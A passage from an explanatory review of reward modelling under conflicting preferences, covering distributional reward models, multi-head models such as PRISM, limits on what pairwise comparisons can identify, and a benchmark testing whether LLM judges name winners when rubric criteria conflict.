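Whether the agent should make dough depends on how far one trusts the sources. If they can be wrong about each feature separately, making dough destroys the agent's chance to make the right meal. If their agreement against making pasta is reliable, the agent should make dough, and leaving the flour alone wastes time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score this experiment by both standards, and the methods that pass under one fail under the other. A distribution broad enough to include the truth when both sources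 are wrong will also keep the agent from acting when both are right.

The Gaussian method can be too cautious even when the sources agree. In another test, both rewards favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. The method gave the cake's weight a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and so about a 22% chance of being negative. The agent using this method did not bake the cake, while the agents using all the other methods did. The standard deviation again comes only from the assumed errors of 1. Because it doesn't change with how well the sources agree, it is too small for reply A's ratings and too large for the cake.

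MIRD's main advantage appeared when one reward had larger numbers than the other. The researchers kept the weight on toast at 1 and varied the weight on cake from 0.01 to 0.7. The agent should make dough and then stop, since the rewards conflict over what to make from it. When the researchers simply added the two rewards, the agent always made toast. It made toast least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, because these methods use simulated behaviour, which depends on what a reward ranks first and not on the size of its numbers. The same property would help if accuracy scores varied more than kindness scores. But agents using MIRD sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning had inferred a negative reward for dough.

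These experiments used five random seeds per method and an environment simple enough to calculate the value of every action exactly. The method handles two sources and assumes rewards are weighted sums of known features, whereas a language model's reward comes from a neural network. Each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation to be practical in realistic settings. They also did not test whether the distributions help a system choose good questions, one of the two uses they had in mind.

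### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Later work has made it practical to learn one reward from many kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, ratings, demonstrations of good behaviour, and "stops", where a supervisor interrupts an agent that is doing badly. Each type has its own formula for how probable the feedback is under a given reward. For example, comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a stop becomes more likely as an agent's mistakes accumulate. A neural network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each action, and training adjusts the network to make all the feedback probable while keeping its predictions close to a prior. Researchers therefore don't need to choose a weight for each type of feedback by hand.

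However, the method assumes that the signals don't contradict each other. It multiplies the likelihoods of all the feedback, on the assumption that every type depends on the same reward and is otherwise independent. The network also describes each reward with a bell curve, which has only one peak. If ratings and comparisons gave strong evidence for opposite conclusions about a reward, the estimate would have to fall between them or favor one of them.

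Baur and colleagues tested what happens when one type of feedback is worse than the model assumes. In two grid worlds, an agent that learned from all four types kept at least 90% of its normal performance when either comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Agents that learned from a single corrupted type sometimes kept as little as 10%. When the demonstrations were corrupted, the agent that learned from all four types kept only 38% to 50%. A likely reason is that the model treated demonstrations as nearly perfect, so bad ones counted as strong evidence.

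The corruption was mostly noise. For instance, the simulated annotators chose almost at random while the model assumed they were reliable. Other feedback can outweigh random errors more easily than it can outweigh a consistent bias, such as a judge's habit of giving every blunt reply a 2. All the feedback was simulated, and Baur and colleagues leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

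*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows the sources to contradict each other. It gives each source its own reward and measures how far that source's choices depart from those of an ideal judge. Its analysis relies on a limit on the total departure over all of training. A source that makes occasional mistakes may stay within this limit, but one that always judges kindness differently adds to its total with every comparison.

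## Can a reward model learn the spread of judgments instead of one score?

Developers can give each source its own reward only if they know which judgments came from which source. Most preference datasets don't record this and pool comparisons from many annotators, who sometimes were given different instructions. Developers can still train a reward model on such data to predict a distribution of the scores each reply would get from different people or under different criteria.

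Psychologists have modelled choices with bell curves since the 1920s. For language models, the idea goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion in the instructions or a passing mood. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though this harms poorer students much more than it benefits the majority.

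### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs of replies equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The training loss is lowest when each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, so a reply that wins more often gets a higher score.

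Suppose half the annotators judge only accuracy and the other half judge only kindness. Reply A (8 for accuracy, 2 for kindness) and reply B (5 and 5) then split the vote evenly. Reply F scores 7 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, so it is worse than A on both.

| Comparison | Accuracy annotators choose | Kindness annotators choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | 50–50 |
| A against F | A | A | 100–0 |
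| B against F | F | B | 50–50 |

Reply A now wins 75% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and F wins 25%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, although the annotators were evenly split between A and B. The model's preference for A depends on F, a reply that nobody would send. If F had scored 4 on both criteria instead, B would have come out ahead by the same margin.

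Borda count also encourages strategic voting. If the kindness annotators pretended to prefer F to A, A's average would fall to 50%, tying it with B.

The rule also takes little account of how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people rate one reply 1 and another 0.5, while the remaining 10% find the first reply offensive and rate it −10 and the second 0.5. The first reply has the lower average rating, −0.1 against 0.5, but still gets the higher Borda count.

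The ranking by Borda count matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. The two rankings can differ when some replies are more contested than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, however much data it has.

### Two ways to predict a distribution

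Distributional preference learning doesn't remove this limit, but it aims to show where hidden context matters. The mean-and-variance version predicts a bell curve for each reply, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that reply a beats reply b is then

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is again the area under the normal curve. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If a leads by one point and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance is 76%. If both are 3, it is 59%. The model can therefore explain a split vote either by a small lead or by a wide spread.

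The categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. It calculates the chance that a beats b by adding the probabilities of every combination in which a scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, so it could represent a split where half of the raters score kindness at 9 and half at 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. Above 0.8, it is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. An option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than one at 0.7, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.7 wins 80%. A standard model's scores followed the win rates, while the distributional models gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

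They also define a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

A value near 1 means the text of the replies explains most of the variation in utility. A low value means something outside the text has a large influence.

### Helpful labels mixed with harmless ones

The main test by Siththaranjan and colleagues closely resembles training a reward model on criteria that disagree. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some comparisons by which reply was more helpful and others by which was more harmless. The researchers trained models on both parts together without indicating which criterion applied. They then checked whether each model scored harmful replies above safe ones on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A separate test measured how often the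 models picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
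| Categorical, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse versions rank replies by the score each has only a 1% chance of falling below. One jailbreak asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gives the harmful article a higher mean than a refusal but a much wider spread, so the article's lower end falls below the refusal's.

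Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself. Using mean scores, both distributional models ranked the harmful reply first more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the risk-averse rule, and even the best rate was well above the 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. A developer who knows which criterion each annotator applied could train two models and combine them explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody recorded the criterion.

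Risk aversion also involves a value judgment. If reply A's distribution has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, its 1st percentile is about −2. Reply B has the same mean and almost no spread, so its 1st percentile is near 5 and it ranks higher on that measure. Avoiding contested replies makes sense when the disagreement is about helping someone commit a crime. In a medical conversation, the same rule would favour bland replies over accurate ones that some patients find blunt.

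The r² measure did reflect the mixture, dropping for both models when the helpfulness and harmlessness data were combined. With the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single value means little, because the two models give such different values for the same data.

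### How often people really disagree

HH-RLHF has one label per comparison, so it can't show how people's judgments vary. *Diverging Preferences*, first posted in 2024, released the individual judgments behind two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which had been public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. After excluding pairs on which all the annotators saw a tie or only a slight difference, the paper found that annotators preferred different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

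The team read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four groups: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. One pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
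| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements about refusals were mostly about whether to refuse or how to word the refusal. Even disagreements in the "errors" category can have causes other than carelessness, since annotators may miss a mistake in a reply or differ on how much it matters. Training on the majority vote treats all these disagreements as noise. Sorting them into categories also takes some judgment, and the researchers agreed with each other moderately (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

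The team then tested whether standard reward models could distinguish unanimous preferences from split ones. The table gives the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes assigned to the reply it scored higher.

| Pairs on which annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| disagreed | 0.798 | 0.722 |
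| disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 |

On MultiPref, the model was most confident about the pairs that divided people most strongly. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority lowered all the probabilities, but they were about the same for contested pairs (0.663) as for agreed ones (0.669). An LLM judge similarly picked a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

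The outputs of distributional models were slightly better at identifying contested pairs. The team measured this using ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Finds contested pairs, MultiPref | Finds contested pairs, HelpSteer2 | Agrees with annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% and 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% and 67.8% |
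| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% and 57.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, graded votes | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% and 68.4% |
| Classifier trained on 1–5 ratings | not applicable | 0.648 | 65.9% (HelpSteer2) |

The version with graded votes distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones and learns from ties, while the 2023 loss does neither. The graded-vote version also allows the two replies' rewards to be correlated during training. The classifier predicts the share of annotators who will give a reply each rating from 1 to 5, and uses the chance of a 1 or a 5 as a sign of disagreement. It was the best at finding contested pairs, probably because ratings contain more information about spread than choices do.

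*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found separated clusters of helpfulness ratings for 28.2% of HelpSteer2 replies, and both low and high ratings for 24.3%. Some of these gaps will be due to chance, because each reply had so few raters. Disagreement also depends on the criterion. MultiPref's annotators agreed completely on harmlessness in 87.1% of cases.

Wang, He and colleagues' own model doesn't require the spread of scores to have a particular shape. It starts from a random number and removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt and reply, to reach a possible score. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores. The sample had several peaks for 63.2% of replies that people had given both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6% of replies whose ratings differed by at most one point. A developer who treated several peaks as a sign that people disagree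 would therefore wrongly flag many replies.

### PRISM: several heads and a router

A distribution with two peaks doesn't show which judgments belong together. In PRISM, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, Zhou and colleagues give the reward model several scoring heads. Each head is a small layer on top of the same frozen language model and predicts a mean and standard deviation for every reply's score. One head might give higher scores to accurate replies, and another to kind replies.

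In the first stage of training, the heads learn from ordinary comparisons. Each head predicts the chance that the chosen reply wins as approximately

P = sigmoid(d / √(1 + λ(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

where d is the chosen reply's lead in mean score, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, and λ is π/8. The strength of the signal that corrects the lead is

(1 − P) / √(1 + λ(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

so a head learns less from a comparison when it is unsure. Suppose a head scores the rejected reply one point above the chosen one. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the smallest value Zhou and colleagues allow, the signal is 0.70. If both are 5, the largest value, it is 0.12. The same loss raises a head's standard deviations when a label contradicts its ranking and lowers them when the label agrees. A head can therefore stop trying to fit comparisons that don't suit it, which leaves them to other heads.

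In the second stage, the heads stay fixed and a router learns how much to weight each one for a given prompt. Some of the training data for this stage includes context, such as the criterion to apply.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a synthetic dataset in which every preference reverses in a different context. For example, one context might be a request for a painting with symbolic elements, and another a request for a particular use of colour. The table shows average accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter base model.

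| Reward model | Has context | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | no | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Several heads, fixed weights | no | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | yes | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| PRISM | yes | 79.1% | 83.2% |

PRISM beats the single-score model by 17 points on RPR, but the single-score model didn't have the context that decides which reply is right. MiCRo, an earlier model with several heads and a router, did have that context, and PRISM beats it by only about one point on each dataset. So most of the improvement seems to come from knowing the criterion and having heads that match it, and at most a small part from the learned variance.

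On RPR, the heads specialised into two groups with opposite rankings, and the researchers could label some heads afterwards as better at humour and storytelling and others as better at rigour and facts. On HelpSteer2, the heads mostly agreed. RPR has reversals built in, so the split there doesn't show that PRISM would find real groups of people in an ordinary dataset.

Other variants differ mainly in how they describe the distribution. URM (uncertainty-aware reward model) and PURM (probabilistic uncertain reward model) predict a mean and a variance. Quantile reward models predict a series of cut-off points, such as the scores below which 10%, 20% and 30% of the distribution lies. They can represent lopsided or two-peaked distributions, but the predicted cut-offs can cross, so that the 20% point falls below the 10% point. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison on five benchmarks, the URM model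 averaged 66.1, their own model 66.2 and a quantile model of similar size 64.1. These benchmarks test whether a model picks the right reply, so they don't measure how well it predicts the spread. LLM judges can also be fine-tuned to predict the full distribution of human preferences, as in *Judging with Confidence* (2025).

### What comparisons can't identify

All these models have to infer the spread from their training data, and comparisons contain surprisingly little information about it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the mean-and-variance formula gives the same probabilities if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% win rate, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. (The r² measure survives this, because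 the multiplier cancels out.)

Relative spreads are hard to determine as well. Two replies have two means and two standard deviations. Fixing a zero point and a unit leaves two unknowns, which a single win rate cannot determine. With three replies, there are four unknowns and only three win rates. MultiPref has only two replies per prompt, so a model can learn their spreads only by generalising from similar prompts.

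Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds and label whether each reply exceeds them. If a reply has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 4 and a 16% chance of exceeding one of 7, its bell curve must have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Without the thresholds, a mean-and-variance model did about as well as Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. It scored 73.2% to Bradley–Terry's 71.7% when trained on MultiPref, and 78.7% to 79.4% when trained on HelpSteer3, a later dataset. With the thresholds, accuracy was between 78% and 84%. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, which also supply extra information about quality. A spread fitted to one judge's labels also may not match the spread of opinion among people.

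Even a perfectly measured win rate does not show why annotators split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what can be learned when anonymous annotators must choose one of two replies. A 50–50 vote could come from annotators who all hesitate, from two camps with firm, opposing preferences, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. Collecting more votes from new annotators will not distinguish these cases, but asking annotators other questions will.

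| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hesitates | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by τ, which is twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator gives different answers when asked twice. If these rates are 50% and 20%, τ is 0.6. Its maximum is 1, which occurs when annotators are split evenly between two answers and never change their minds. The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from the person's stable views, so someone who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are.

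Even a camp of annotators who answer consistently may not be expressing a considered value, because people can misread a question the same way every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also argues that some annotations reflect no underlying preference, and that researchers should ask how much signal a response contains before they aggregate it. Repeating questions would reveal some of these cases, but repeating them for every pair is expensive, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

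Anonymous comparisons also don't show which reply would be a good compromise. Suppose half of the patients rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and Y is the compromise because it is everyone's second choice. The pairs also split 50–50 if half of the patients rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, but then X is the compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting richer feedback than binary choices. Asking people to compare all three replies at once would distinguish these two cases, though *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) describes two different populations that even three-way comparisons can't distinguish.

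Recording which annotator made each comparison helps more. If each annotator makes several comparisons, an algorithm can group those who choose alike. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that this can recover accurate scores for most annotators, assuming everyone in a group has the same scores.

Individual votes therefore cannot separate PRISM's heads. Two heads that each favour a different reply with certainty fit a 50–50 vote exactly as well as one head that gives both replies the same score. Patterns across many prompts may fit one explanation better, and the context in the second stage can show which criterion applies. Without such evidence, the number of heads and their starting values could determine what looks like a group.

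### Is the learned variance epistemic?

Zhou and colleagues call the standard deviations in PRISM a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is what the model doesn't know. *RewardUQ* instead classifies learned means and variances under aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data, and measures epistemic uncertainty with other methods, such as ensembles. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise say that their distributions describe hidden context and would stay wide even with unlimited data.

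This dispute is partly about terminology, since Zhou and colleagues use "epistemic" for an annotator's own lack of conviction. In the usual sense of the term, *RewardUQ*'s classification is right. If annotators split 60–40 on a certain kind of comparison, collecting more votes won't remove the conflict that keeps PRISM's variance up. The reverse case, low variance despite little data, is more dangerous. If a head has seen only ten comparisons of some unusual kind and its ranking agrees with all ten labels, every label pushes its variance down, whereas a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay high.

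Zhou and colleagues have evidence that the variance rises on unfamiliar material. The average variance was 25% higher on RewardBench, which PRISM had not been trained on, than on HelpSteer2. This makes the variance a useful warning sign, but the two sets also contain different kinds of prompts, some of which may be more contested. The training loss doesn't require the variance to rise on unfamiliar replies, so a developer shouldn't rely on it doing so.

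### Losing the link between replies

A separate distribution of scores for each reply doesn't record whether the same people like both. Suppose half of the patients rate reply A at 7 and a slightly warmer version, A′, at 8. The other half dislike the style and rate them 2 and 3. Every patient prefers A′, but a model that draws each reply's score independently will sometimes compare a 3 for A′ with a 7 for A, so it estimates only a 75% chance that a patient prefers A′.

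Because A′ wins every one of these comparisons, a mean-and-variance model trained on them would learn a small variance relative to the gap in means, even though opinions of both replies differ widely. The learned variance reflects how contested the choice is and misses any disagreement that affects both replies equally. Ratings of individual replies would show that disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* uses a correlation term to allow for this shared disagreement during training, but estimates the term from the share of ties, which is zero in this example.

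PRISM's heads keep the link in the first stage, because each head scores both replies. In the second stage, the formula also compares one head's score for the winner with another head's score for the loser. Comparisons don't fix a head's zero point, so different heads may have different zero points. Suppose two heads with equal weight each give A′ a 90% chance of beating A, but one head's scores are all ten points higher. The comparisons across heads then average 50%, which lowers the combined prediction to 70%, even though both heads predict 90%.

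Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise the objection for sequences of actions in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose one group of users values the first two of three actions at 10 and the third at 0, and another group has the opposite values. Each action then has the same distribution, an even chance of 10 or 0. But taking the first two actions gives one group 20 and the other nothing, while taking the first and third gives both groups 10. A model with a separate distribution for each action can't tell the fair plan from the unfair one.

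They consider this harmless for single chatbot replies, where the risk of a reply depends only on its own distribution. That is correct for judging one reply in isolation, but the example of A and A′ shows that the link matters when a system chooses between two replies. It also matters over a long conversation, where the same patient reads every reply.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every output from one point of view. Their algorithm goes through the comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidate functions that rank each pair correctly. If no remaining candidate does, it keeps them all and moves on. Different orders favour different points of view, so repeating the process produces a varied set. They prove that the best policy for each group is among those the search looks for, but the proof assumes that the labels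 contain no noise. And without annotator identities, the data still don't show which judgments belong together, so a candidate could combine one group's view of jokes with another's view of medical advice.

If developers know who gave each rating, a model can predict each annotator's own ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, contrasts such models with those that predict only the overall distribution for an item. A model of individual annotators would predict that a particular patient gives A 7 and A′ 8, which preserves the link between that patient's ratings of the two replies. However, developers must collect several judgments from each person and record who made them, and they have no record for a new patient.

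## What should be concluded when the criteria leave the winner open?

A model of individual annotators can predict how a particular patient would rate each reply. Suppose reply A gets 8 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, while reply B gets 5 for both. Even if these ratings are exact, they don't determine which reply is better unless we know how to trade accuracy against kindness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan and colleagues propose that when this trade-off is unknown, a judge should name a winner only if every trade-off the rubric permits favours the same reply.

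### Permitted weights and the score interval

The calculation uses the score differences between two replies, x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where a positive number favours the first reply, and a set W of permitted weightings. Each weighting is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Whoever is responsible for the rubric can restrict W with conditions such as "accuracy counts for at least 0.3".

Every permitted weighting w gives one difference in total score, w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ. Together they fill an interval:

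[smallest difference over W, largest difference over W].

If the whole interval is above zero, the first reply wins. If it is all below zero, the second reply wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't support a winner.

In the question about getting to campus, the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two weightings described earlier give totals of +0.4 and −0.4. If the rubric permits both weightings and everything between them, the interval runs from −0.4 to +0.4, and the criteria don't support naming either answer the winner.

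Suppose the hospital says only that accuracy should count for between 0.3 and 0.7 of the total when comparing the two replies to the patient. Reply A's total is then between 3.8 and 6.2, while reply B's is 5 at any weight in that range. A's total minus B's ranges from −1.2 to +1.2, so the comparison is undetermined. If the hospital raises the lower limit to 0.55 and the scores on each criterion stay the same, the difference ranges from 0.3 to 1.2 and A wins.

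The interval has to be for the difference between the two replies' scores. Their separate score ranges can overlap even when one reply is better under every permitted weight, as with reply A and its slightly warmer version A′.

A comparison can be undecided without being a conflict. If the permitted weights ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, A's lead over B would range from 0 to 1.2, so B could tie with A but never beat it. If two replies have identical scores, they tie under every weighting. Pan and colleagues add that such a tie in the model doesn't mean a person would be indifferent.

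A developer might prefer to average over the permitted weights. If every accuracy weight from 0.35 to 0.7 is equally likely, A wins with an expected total of 5.15. But unless the hospital has a definite weight in mind, that assumption is an extra premise, and it determines the winner here.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from decision analysis, the study of how to help people make complicated choices. Analysts often infer a person's priorities from a few example choices. Many sets of priorities usually fit the examples, and picking one is arbitrary. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) proposed keeping them all, an approach known as robust ordinal regression. In their terms, one option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the examples, and possibly preferred if it is at least as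 good under at least one.

Their value functions are more flexible than weighted sums. Each criterion has its own curve, which can rise at any rate but never fall, and an option's value is the sum of its heights on these curves. Raising kindness from 2 to 5 can therefore add more value than raising it from 5 to 8.

In their worked example, the head of a company that makes farm tools wants to hire an international sales manager. Each candidate has scores out of 100 for sales experience, international experience and human qualities. Fourny has 25, 30 and 12, and Fleichman has 7, 55 and 12. The scores alone don't rank them, because each beats the other on one criterion. The head has attended both interviews and prefers Fourny. Calvet has 26, 40 and 44, which beats Fourny on all three criteria. His preference for Fourny therefore also places Calvet above Fleichman, although the head never compared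 the two and Calvet has less international experience.

Any statement that doesn't already follow from the scores settles at least one more pair. Pan and colleagues similarly prove that narrowing the set of permitted weights keeps every winner the set already supported and may add new ones. They also prove that any rule that settles more pairs will sometimes name a winner that at least one permitted weighting doesn't favour.

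People's statements can also contradict each other. The head of the company later ranked two more candidates whose interviews he had missed, and Greco and colleagues report that no value function of this form fitted the longer ranking. Their method traced the problem to two incompatible statements, and the head withdrew the one about a candidate he hadn't met. A person can also mark some statements as less certain than others. The method then shows which conclusions follow from the firm statements alone and which depend on the doubtful ones.

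### Pareto dominance

If the hospital has said only that every criterion counts for something, a reply is a supported winner only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Reply A′ dominates A, but neither A nor B dominates the other. A′'s win over A depends on every criterion counting for something, because the two would tie if kindness had a weight of zero.

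Dominance doesn't require anyone to defend a choice of weights, but it leaves some obvious cases open. A reply that gives the wrong dose might score 0 for accuracy and 6 for kindness, while a correct reply scores 9 and 5. Neither dominates, because the wrong reply is slightly kinder. But if accuracy has a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and kindness has the rest, the correct reply leads by 2 to 6 points, so even a loose limit on the weights is enough to settle such a case.

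Adding criteria gives two replies more ways to conflict. If either reply can win or tie on each of five criteria, there are 243 possible patterns. One reply dominates in 62 of them, one pattern is a tie on everything, and the other 180 are conflicts. Greco and colleagues accordingly call the ranking that dominance provides "usually very poor". In practice, dominance can settle more comparisons than this count suggests, because a reply that wins on one criterion often wins on others too.

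### Do LLM judges notice that a comparison is open?

To find out, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a benchmark of simple tasks such as comparing two numbers or converting units. It has five pass-or-fail criteria: a correct answer, the required supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and the use of a particular word. A program checks every response, so the correct verdict on each criterion is known.

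One task is to identify the larger number, 66 or 11. Both responses answer correctly, but one breaks the word limit and the other leaves out a required fact. Because the task doesn't include a rule for weighing these failures against each other, the criteria don't support choosing either response as the winner.

In the main test, six open-weight judges, with reasoning switched off, each received a list of which response won each criterion, so they didn't have to read any responses. Their instructions were to name a winner only if one response dominated, and explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority voting. All six were right on all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 ties. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often named a winner anyway.

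| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Conflicts in which it chose the same response after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses. Most of the unsupported verdicts depended on that order. For example, GLM-4-9B chose the first response in both runs for 766 of the pairs. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them went to the response that won more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden deciding by majority.

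With pass-or-fail criteria, majority voting gives the same result as equal weights, so minor criteria can together outweigh correctness. A model could also make the same choices by counting labels, which may be a simpler explanation than a preference for equal weights.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models judged all 243 patterns in three notations and both orders, with three random seeds. They named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts without reasoning, but in only two with it. In one of those two, the model acknowledged a four-to-one conflict and then gave the majority's choice. With reasoning, all 3,402 judgments of clear cases were correct, so the models weren't just withholding a winner every time.

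The harder condition is closer to ordinary use, where a judge reads the responses and nobody has stated a trade-off. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged 200 conflicts in both orders, giving 400 judgments with the explicit rule and 400 without it. It never named a winner with the rule, but named one in 176 judgments without it. When it named a winner and there was a majority, it always sided with the majority. It named a winner in 5% of one-against-one conflicts, 66% of two-against-one conflicts and 96% of four-against-one conflicts.

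Naming a winner broke no instruction here, because the prompt allowed it. The trouble is that in 119 cases, or 29.8% of the 400, GPT-6.1-sol didn't mention any premise that would justify the choice. In 52 of those cases it gave only the verdicts on the criteria and a winner. A developer reading such an output would have no way of knowing that the winner depended on counting the criteria equally. (The two conditions also used different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.)

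The aggregation step is easy to fix by having a judge score the criteria and a few lines of code apply the rule to the scores. But this doesn't correct the scores themselves. Pan and colleagues also used real chatbot replies from MultiPref, including 23 pairs where the criteria conflicted and all four human raters agreed on every criterion. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments of these pairs. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores had one reply dominating where the four raters had seen a conflict.

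### Whose scores?

MultiPref also allows a test without any LLM judge. Each rater said which reply was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, then gave an overall preference. If one reply dominates on those three judgments, the rater should prefer it overall.

That prediction was almost always right. On 2,707 comparisons with a clear overall preference, dominance on the rater's own judgments contradicted that preference 16 times, or 0.6%. When Pan and colleagues replaced the rater's three judgments with the average of the other three raters' and applied the same rule to the same comparisons, it was wrong 780 times, or 28.8%. In a separate test on 2,175 comparisons, the rule was wrong 29.9% of the time with a single other rater's judgments and 0.6% with the rater's own, so averaging wasn't the cause of the errors.

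The halo effect may have helped keep the 0.6% so low. The 28.8% matters more for a reward model, which never has the user's own criterion scores and must rely on someone else's. Differences in expertise may explain some of the gap. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same dataset, describes two of each pair's four annotators as experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two as ordinary crowdworkers. Whatever the cause, a verdict that follows perfectly from the scores can still be wrong for more than a quarter of users.

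The 23 conflicts on which all four raters agreed are the closest real parallel to replies A and B. In seven of them, raters had opposite overall preferences. In four of those seven, some raters with opposite preferences also agreed on how large each difference was. Among the 50 pairs without a conflict, no two raters had opposite preferences. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people can agree on every score and still weigh the criteria differently.

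### What a partial trade-off settles

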